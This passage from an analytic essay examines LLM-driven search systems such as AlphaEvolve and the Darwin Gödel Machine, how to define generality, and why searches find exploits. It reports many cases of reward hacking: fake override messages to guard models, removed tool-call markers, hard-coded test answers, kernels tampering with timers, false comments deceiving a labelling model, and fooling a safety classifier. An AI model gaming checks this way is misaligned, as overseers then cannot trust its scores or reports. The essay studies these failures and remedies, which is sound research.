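The Darwin Gödel Machine raises the separate problem of how to count tasks. Fixing faults in Python projects is one task in the sense that one benchmark measures it, but it involves reading unfamiliar code, running tests, editing files and, in this system, rewriting the agent. A loose enough definition would count even "do whatever the user asks" as one task.

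The budget premise is the best supported. All three searches stopped when their designers intended. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, every candidate has a fixed time limit, so total processor time grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model, as Georgiev and colleagues point out. But limiting the amount of searching does not limit the kind of solution found. The agent that removed the markers for detecting imaginary tool calls needed only two modifications to get a perfect score. Programs can also remain in use after a run ends. *Hyperagents* started new runs with programs taken from finished ones.

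### The case for "general"

The case for calling these systems general is that generality means performance across tasks, and the same engine accepts any objective that somebody can score. People have used AlphaEvolve for data-centre scheduling, chip design and the kissing number problem without rebuilding it. Georgiev and colleagues say that, unlike traditional methods, it can cover large classes of problems at once without much expert supervision for each.

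"Any objective that somebody can score" excludes every task without an automatic score. Even among tasks that have one, Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective on large collections of loosely related problems, such as packing problems. That scope is broad for a mathematical tool but far narrower than the range of tasks people do.

One reply to the case for generality is that a single run can be narrow even if the engine is general. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, accepts any valid program in its language, but a calculator built with it still only does arithmetic. By the same reasoning, Borg's scheduling rule is narrow even though the engine that found it also arranges spheres.

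The reply is right about most products, but the comparison between AlphaEvolve and a compiler has limits. A programmer decides what the calculator will do, and the compiler only translates that decision. AlphaEvolve's user supplies a starting program and a way to score candidates, but the language model supplies many of the ideas, so the output of a run is harder to predict from its inputs.

A compiler can also compile another compiler, so its output can be as general as the compiler itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine is similar because each agent can write the next one. AlphaEvolve is partly similar in search mode, where the candidates are search programs, but each run applies them to a single problem.

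### Three definitions of generality

Three well-known definitions give AlphaEvolve quite different ratings. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a number. An agent $\pi$ acts in an environment $\mu$ and receives observations and rewards. Its universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

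Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards add up to at most 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in one environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing elsewhere, scores $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A crude learner that earns only 0.1 in a single 10-bit environment scores $0.1\times2^{-10}$, about 100 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below an agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, takes the most promising one 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. An evolved packing rule would also score very low.

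The engine is harder to rate. In Legg and Hutter's setting, every reward along the way counts and the agent cannot undo its actions. AlphaEvolve tries thousands of candidates, and most failures use up only computing time. With a simulator of each environment to practise in, it would presumably rate far above any specialist, but much of that rating would be due to the simulator. Legg and Hutter remark that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions can eventually work. That describes FunSearch, with its millions of samples, better than it describes AlphaEvolve.

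The rating also depends on the weights. With most of the weight on chess, Deep Blue would come near the top. Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept this justification. No program can compute $K$ for every environment, so the definition can rank clear cases but can't give an exact rating for AlphaEvolve.

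*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Chollet argues that skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. In his view, a chess program's skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who created it, and the process of creating the program should not be confused with the resulting artifact. An evolved packing rule is also an artifact, and the search that found it is part of the process.

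Chollet also grades how well a system handles situations that differ from earlier ones:

- **None.** A sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalize to. The verified quantum circuits belong here too, so a low grade doesn't make a product less useful.
- **Local.** The system copes with new cases from a known distribution. FunSearch's Weibull packing rule goes no further than this.
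- **Broad.** The system handles a whole category of tasks, including some that its creators could not have foreseen, without further human intervention.
- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other intelligent species.

The AlphaEvolve engine falls somewhere between local and broad. It can handle problems its developers never considered, but a person has to intervene by writing an evaluator for each one. Its record on 67 problems is weaker evidence of flexibility than it appears, because Georgiev and colleagues prepared for every problem. Chollet argues that a benchmark still measures skill, however many tasks it has, as long as developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them.

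Chollet also separates situations that are new to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. This distinction is hard to apply to results such as AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya construction, because the language model was trained on much of the mathematical literature. *Hyperagents* comes closer to measuring what Chollet wants to measure, since it compared how fast programs with and without earlier experience improved at an unfamiliar task.

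*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions like Chollet's can be too tight, because the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Definitions based on performance can instead be so loose that existing systems meet them easily.

The best-known performance definition, from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. It places them on a grid of performance and generality. Performance ranges from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A system is narrow if it does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

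The grid lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman narrow AI. AlphaEvolve would probably go in the same column. It matched or beat the best known result on most of the 67 problems, which is excellent performance on a clearly scoped set of tasks. It also lacks some of the metacognition, since its loop has no step for checking whether the evaluator matches what the user wants. In the logic puzzle, the language model manipulated the guards instead of reporting the problem.

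Morris and colleagues list a compiler as narrow on their grid, although it accepts any program, because translating programs is a single task. By that standard, improving programs against a score is also a single task, and AlphaEvolve is narrow no matter how many subjects it covers. They also list an early version of Gemini, the model family that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, as general. A narrow system can therefore have a general component that produces most of its new ideas.

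A scale of generality with more than two levels would fit such systems better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose such a scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they objected to the binary split and based their five levels on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also builds on the grid, with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that a general system should match. AlphaEvolve would have a very uneven profile across these abilities.

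So the same engine might rate highly under Legg and Hutter's definition (if someone supplied the simulators), in the middle under Chollet's, and as narrow on the grid. All three definitions measure what a system can achieve, but not what it can access while running, which was the problem in the logic puzzle and the GPU memory exploits.

### Strong optimization and bounded services

The services model relies heavily on narrowness. Drexler argues that strong optimization can make a system safer by confining it to its task, whereas many writers treat optimization power as a source of danger. Engineers who optimize a car for racing leave out the passenger seats. Similarly, an efficient translation system won't contain a route planner, because the planner would use resources without improving the translations.

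The Weibull packing rule supports this. Selection made it nearly perfect on one kind of load and worse than every simple rule on the others, without any explicit constraint against versatility.

Drexler attaches conditions, however. The objective should be bounded in space, time and scope, and it should penalise both resource use and off-task effects. Most of the evaluators in these searches had the bounds, but few penalised off-task effects. In the logic puzzle, the honest strategy averaged $83 and the fake override $110. A $30 penalty for telling a guard to ignore its rules would have reduced the override's average to $80, below that of the honest strategy. But to penalise the trick, the designers would have had to think of it beforehand or have some way to recognise it.

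The argument also assumes that optimization acts on the component with the unwanted capability. That is true when engineers train a translation system from scratch, but AlphaEvolve's selection acts on candidate programs. The language model that writes them keeps its knowledge of history, chemistry and prompt injection however long the search runs, and removing that knowledge would take extra work. Selection can therefore produce very specialized programs without narrowing the model.

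Drexler anticipated systems with broad knowledge, as his translation example shows. AlphaEvolve's proposer also applies broad knowledge to a limited task, receiving a prompt and returning edits. But a person reads a translation, while AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, and in the logic puzzle that program sent messages to other models.

Drexler's other control is to restrict information at a component's boundaries, because a system cannot use information that is absent from both its training and its inputs. This works well for an antenna search but much less well for a language model, which has already been trained on a large share of what people have written.

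### What language models changed

OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and specialization soon looked less economical. Suppose a company needs AI for ten tasks, and a separate system for each would cost $100 million, or $1 billion in total. A general model that costs $300 million to build and $5 million to adapt to each task would cost $350 million. For a single task, the separate system is cheaper, at $100 million against $305 million, but the general model is cheaper for four or more.

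Critics of the services model argue that a sufficiently general model could make many tasks cheap to automate at about the same time, whereas the services model suggested that automation would spread gradually, one task at a time. The services would also share a base model, so a flaw in it could appear in the translator, the scheduler and the coding tool together, and checks that assume independent systems would be less reliable.

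Defenders of Drexler's model reply that generality makes specialization easier. Developers can adapt a general model to one role with further training or just a prompt, and smaller specialized versions are cheaper to run. AlphaEvolve is evidence for both sides. Its products are as specialized as the services Drexler described, but they come from a shared general model, and building a new service takes a person a few hours. Even defenders concede that general agents now look easier to build than they did in 2019.

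Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) explains the services model by saying that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. The example shows how much has changed since then, because someone could make that request if both services were the same language model with different prompts.

Alexander's doubts have held up better. One is that tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, may need general common sense. Alexander also asks how far developers can separate agency from thinking, since people constantly decide what to look at, which book to read or which part of a problem to try next. The early search loops made such decisions by fixed rules. In the quantum-circuit project, the agents chose what to simulate and which ideas to pursue, which looked much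 more like agency even though the task was still bounded.

The name of a service also doesn't show which strategies the service will consider. "Improve this image classifier" could describe a program that tries ten values of the learning rate and returns the best. It could also describe a coding agent with a network connection, which might consider taking over other computers to run more experiments. The two may look alike from outside for years, but the first cannot consider using the network because its search space contains only ten numbers. To find out whether a service is bounded, someone has to examine how it works and what it can reach.

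### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a distinction that helps explain why search loops seem safer than agents. A selection process, such as the standard optimization method simulated annealing, can try any element of its search space, get feedback and try again, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, so every adjustment matters and affects which options remain.

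The distinction also affects how to measure optimization power. A selection process has an explicit search space, so anyone can compare its result with a random draw from that space. To measure a missile's optimization power, someone has to decide which hypothetical flights to compare with the actual one.

AlphaEvolve is a selection process. It can test a thousand bad schedulers in a simulator without delaying any real jobs. The winning scheduler then becomes part of a control process, because each job it places in a real data centre changes where the next ones can go. Demski notes that people often design controllers through search like this. A controller can also use search itself, as when a chess program searches through many possible moves before making one that it can't take back.

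A good search also involves some control. Each evaluation permanently uses up part of the budget, so an agent with 90 evaluations has to choose them carefully. Demski does not claim to have found a sharp boundary between selection and control. The distinction between optimizing offline and optimizing as events unfold comes close, but natural selection is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection even though it takes place entirely in the real world. Demski suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

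A rejected candidate can still have consequences, because the evaluator has to run it, and for those few seconds it can affect anything it has access to. If a program deletes a shared file while the evaluator is scoring it, the file is gone even if the program ranks last. The longer the candidates run and the more they can access, the less the process resembles selection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents working on a bounded evaluation task acted far outside it in July 2026.

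"Narrow" therefore fairly describes most of the objectives and products in these cases, but it does not reliably describe the rest of each system. The table rates the cases on all five features. The ratings are judgements, and the access column covers everything candidates could reach in practice, including unintended access.

| Case | Objective | Proposer's knowledge | Search space | Access | Product |
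|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | narrow | none | medium: any wiring of ten transistors | broad: radio signals in the room | narrow |
| ST5 antenna | narrow | none | narrow: one bent wire | narrow: a simulator | narrow |
| DARTS | narrow | none beyond the search data | narrow: cells from a fixed list of operations | narrow: training and validation images | narrow |
| AutoML-Zero | narrow | none | medium: short programs without loops | narrow: small datasets | medium: a learning algorithm |
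| FunSearch | narrow | broad, but little used | narrow: one function | narrow: returns only numbers | narrow |
| AlphaEvolve on Borg | narrow | broad | narrow: one scoring function | narrow: a workload simulator | narrow |
| AlphaEvolve on the logic puzzle | narrow | broad | broad: programs that write free text | medium: three other language models | narrow |
| AI CUDA Engineer | narrow | broad | broad: GPU programs | medium: leftover results in memory | narrow |
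| Verified quantum circuits | narrow | broad | medium: circuits with proofs | medium: workspace files, but not the frozen specification | narrow |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | medium: a coding benchmark | broad | broad: the agent's own code | broad: shell commands and its own logging code | broad: a coding agent |

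## What the discoveries and the exploits reveal

A search loop keeps candidates that score well, whether they are good algorithms or tricks. This section first looks at what the discoveries have in common, then at when a high score is misleading.

### Old ideas in new places

Many of the discoveries are short, readable programs, such as the Borg scheduling rule and FunSearch's cap-set functions. This was partly luck. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the team didn't know in advance whether the best cap sets had short descriptions.

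Other discoveries apply a known technique in a new field. Besides Hamilton's method for dividing seats, Cheng and colleagues list a program that repairs faulty traffic counts in a computer network using Kirchhoff's current law, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. If a router's counters show 100 packets arriving and only 60 and 30 leaving on its two outgoing links, at least one counter is probably wrong. Another program orders database transactions with something like a Borda count, a voting method. It works out which order is more efficient for each pair of transactions, then ranks every transaction by its total.

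The fast load balancer for experts is also simple. It sorts the experts by load and deals them out to the GPUs from left to right, then from right to left. With loads of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and three GPUs, each GPU gets a total load of 7 (6 + 1, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3). The starting program looked for the least-loaded GPU for each expert in turn and took 693 milliseconds. The zigzag is a fixed pattern that a computer can apply to all the experts at once, and it took 1.5 milliseconds.

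Some of these discoveries may have come from the language model's training data. On one version of the transaction problem, the search rebuilt the best published rule from a random start, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the paper in training. But searches recombined old ideas before language models existed. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments at random and reused the promising ones as parts. Krenn gave it two crystals that emit pairs of photons in three possible colours, and assumed that the resulting quantum state could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a state with ten by arranging the light paths so that which crystal produced the photons became a further variable. This technique dated from an experiment of the early 1990s that Krenn did not know about, and nobody had connected it with entanglement.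 Krenn's team then worked out the general principle by hand.

Several cases don't fit the pattern of short, readable programs. Cheng and colleagues say they readily understood their evolved programs, but these averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve and 458 with ShinkaEvolve. FunSearch's Weibull packing rule is short but hard to understand. The 48-multiplication formula is a list of coefficients, and parts of Thompson's circuit remain unexplained.

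The discoveries are most reliable on the kinds of cases the evaluator covered. Cheng and colleagues tested this with their scheduler for interruptible cloud machines. When they scored candidates on a single pattern of machine availability, the resulting scheduler did worse on other workloads. Scoring on more varied patterns reduced the problem. The main exceptions are results with proofs, such as the three-dimensional Kakeya construction, which holds for infinitely many primes that nobody tested. Some discoveries without proofs also transferred well, including AmoebaNet's cells, but this had to be confirmed by further tests.

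### Conditions for an exploit

An exploit occurs when some candidate scores well but fails the objective, the search space contains that candidate, and the proposer can reach it within the budget. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the exploit.

The last condition gives less protection as the search gets longer. If each proposal independently has a probability $p$ of being an exploit, the chance of at least one in $N$ proposals is

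$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one such proposal is 1 percent after 10 proposals, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99 percent after 5,000. One such proposal may be enough, because selection keeps the highest-scoring proposal.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 large programs, including a C compiler. The agents could run a visible set of tests, while a hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination. Partway through one run, the search had a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The search selected the table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

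Exploits don't require an intention to cheat. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the two could not work together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found that failures of this kind were much more common than deliberate exploits.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, suppose 1,000 programs have scores spread evenly between 50 and 80, each equal to the program's true quality, and one exploit scores 97 but is worthless. Across all 1,001 programs, the correlation between score and quality is still about 0.94. A program picked at random almost certainly has an accurate score, but picking the program with the highest score selects the exploit.

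Goodhart's law describes a common tendency, but it does not apply when every candidate that scores well also meets the intended goal. FunSearch's score for a cap set is the size of a valid set, which is exactly what the mathematicians wanted to maximize. Searching harder for a high score can only help, provided that the candidate programs cannot tamper with the evaluator.

### The gaps that exploits used

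The table sorts the main exploits by the weakness in the evaluator that made them possible. Some could go in more than one row.

| Gap | Exploits | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | load balancer that gave most experts no weight; cache rule that kept every token; scheduler that ran 3 of 300 transactions; agent that removed the markers for real tool calls | check the condition |
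| Approximate or partial check | irregular functions with wrongly estimated integrals; kernels that calculated in lower precision; ReLU kernel that returned its input; compiler made of stored answers | exact arithmetic, more varied tests |
| Simulator, hardware or test machinery | evolved radio; robots that vibrated across the ground; kernels that reused leftover memory or replaced the timer | repair the simulator, isolate the candidate |
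| Language model in the evaluator | oracle that gave away formulas; guards that obeyed a fake override; puzzles with false comments; prompts that fooled a safety classifier | restrict what the model reads and writes, or replace it |

The last two exploits in the table come from *AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna and colleagues. One involved ACES, a system that generates varied programming puzzles. One language model writes each puzzle, a second labels the skills needed to solve it, and an archive has a place for each combination of skills. In an experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model started to add comments at the top of simple programs, listing skills such as tree traversal as required. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the archive filled up and looked diverse, although most of the code was trivial. The researchers fixed this by showing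 the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

Dharna and colleagues describe the writing model as lying. The loop could have produced the same result without any intent to deceive, because a puzzle with an ambitious comment was more likely to fill an empty place.

The other exploit came from Rainbow Teaming, which uses evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored each prompt by the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found text so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the search's archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers, which was harder to exploit.

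Novikov also told Dharna and colleagues about exploits in FunSearch. Its functions were supposed only to return a result, but because they were ordinary Python code, they could do more. Some changed their input arguments or global variables, and others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected real ones. One located the correct answer in memory and changed it to make the task easier.

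### Stronger proposers

In the computer game NetHack, one standard task for AI agents is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. Earlier methods often failed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained on rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The evaluator credited it with finding the Oracle 40 percent of the time, although it never left the first level. The agent killed and ate a yellow mold, which caused hallucinations that changed every monster's appearance at each step. When a monster next to it happened to look like the Oracle, the evaluator recorded a success.

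Algorithms previously tested on this task had not found the exploit. The agent's developers suspect that the new rewards led it to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, so an evaluator's reliability under weak search is poor evidence of its reliability under stronger search.

Measured exploit rates vary with the model and the setup. In Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, inspectors flagged 7.8 percent of the circle-packing programs from GPT-5.2 Codex as exploits. The rate was 16.6 percent when the agents could consult a record of earlier attempts. The inspectors flagged none from the smaller GPT-5.1 Codex mini. These results come from a single task with two runs per condition. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found that models below a threshold size did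 not visibly exploit the evaluator in its coding environment.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend. Nearly every model did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests. *Frontis-MA1* likewise reports that small models were especially prone to exploits on difficult tasks. One such model shuffled the sample answers that came with a task and submitted them.

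These results are compatible if a stronger model can find more exploits but needs them less because it can solve more tasks honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some evidence that agents exploit tests more when they need to. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. On the 145 sound problems, the agents hard-coded the expected answers at most 2.1 percent of the time. The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected valid solutions, and there the rates were 22 to 44 percent, a large difference, though the sample is small.

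Exploit rates depend on a model's training as well as its size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. It warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because training, prompts and tasks also vary.

A capable model can also recognise an unintended solution and leave it alone. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out for rarely exploiting them and often winning honestly. Gabor and colleagues found that exploit rates fell as ability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the exploits had merely moved to harder tasks. Restraint in one setting is also weak evidence of restraint in another, since a model's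 exploit rate in one type of game did not predict its rate in the others.

A low rate of cheating helps less in a search loop than in ordinary use. If a model cheats in 0.7 percent of attempts, a user who asks once will rarely notice. For 338 independent attempts, the number in one of Vesper's conditions, the formula above gives about a 91 percent chance of at least one exploit, and selection would favor it.

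### Remedies

Exact verification is the strongest remedy, though a solution can still be proved to meet the wrong specification. Many tasks don't allow exact verification. For example, Cheng and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two database queries always give the same answer.

Held-out tests are easier to add, but they need to be a different kind of test from the visible ones. The held-out tests in *SpecBench* combined features that the visible tests covered separately, and they exposed large failures. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and found that this added little. In three cases, a flawed shortcut passed both sets. Held-out tests can also raise false alarms when an honest program misses a rare case.

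Showing the agents more of the difficult tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler.

Restricting edits to a permitted block protects the surrounding code. When Cheng and colleagues let a model rewrite whole files, one program deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. Another reduced the cost of sending data between clouds by 90 percent, but it did so by leaving out some of the data. Restricting edits would have kept the model from changing these lines. However, it doesn't prevent exploits inside the permitted block, and it makes large design changes harder to find.

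Designers can also protect the evaluator. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tests that contradict their instructions, so they can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks, whose tests match the instructions. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still pass by writing special cases for them.

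An evolved program may be able to use an evaluator that it cannot edit. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes an evolved program for sending data between clouds that searched the list of currently running functions for the evaluator, then tried to use it to score several plans and keep the best. The program did not need to edit the evaluator, so preventing this would require running the two separately.

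A written rule gives weaker protection. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports false speed-ups of more than 1,000 times from kernels that returned saved answers, and responds by adding rules against such tricks to every agent's prompt. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) also puts such rules in its prompts, but does not count them as enforcement and relies on code inspection and isolation as well.

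A second model that inspects each candidate, as in Vesper, keeps flagged programs from becoming parents but uses part of the budget. GPT-5.2 Codex produced 338 programs from 40 million tokens with inspection and 452 without it. In the runs without inspection, the top raw score was over 10 billion, although the best known packings score about 2.636.

A much cheaper check would have caught that. The 26 circles must fit in a square of area 1, so their radii satisfy $\pi\sum r_i^2\le 1$, and therefore

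$$\sum r_i\le\sqrt{26\sum r_i^2}\le\sqrt{26/\pi}\approx 2.88.$$

For the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded every score above 3. The best remaining score matched or beat the best from the inspected runs in all four comparisons. Inspection should be more useful on tasks where nobody knows which scores are impossible.

Model inspectors have done well when compared with human judgement. On the sound problems in *EvilGenie*, two of the seven models that Gabor and colleagues tested as judges made no known errors, though the whole set contained only 12 confirmed cases. But an inspector becomes part of the evaluator, and code can mislead a model that reads it, as the false comments in ACES show.

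People can notice harms that nobody thought to score. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning controller that kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The reactor's physicists saw that this strained the machine and asked the developers not to do it again, so the developers removed those coils from the controller's options. But reading the programs that a search produces takes time, and they are getting longer. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people design the evaluation but do not review the kernels.

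### Exploits that nobody notices

Researchers can report only the exploits they notice, and the most noticeable ones have absurd scores. A kernel that seems 1,000 times faster invites suspicion, but a 5 percent gain from the same trick looks like a modest discovery. After finding the program that called its own evaluator, the researchers discarded every score above 0.015, because legitimate programs reached only about 0.01. That filter misses any exploit that scores below the cutoff and would discard a real breakthrough that scores above it.

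Researchers often don't publish the exploits they notice. Sixteen of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* had not been documented before, and Dharna and colleagues say that such stories mostly circulate informally. Novikov's account of FunSearch's exploits appeared more than two years after the system's publication. As with the earlier collection by Lehman and colleagues, nobody knows how many uneventful searches took place or how many exploits were mistaken for successes.

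Studies that examine every submission give better estimates, but they still count only what their checks detect. The 14.5 percent in *SOL-ExecBench* is the share that its runtime checks and a model reviewer flagged. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 flagged cases by hand, spot-checked some of the others, and treat their totals as lower bounds. Planting loopholes, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does, avoids much of this problem because the designers know what to look for. But this method measures how often models use known loopholes, and the loopholes that cause trouble in practice are usually ones the designers did not know about.
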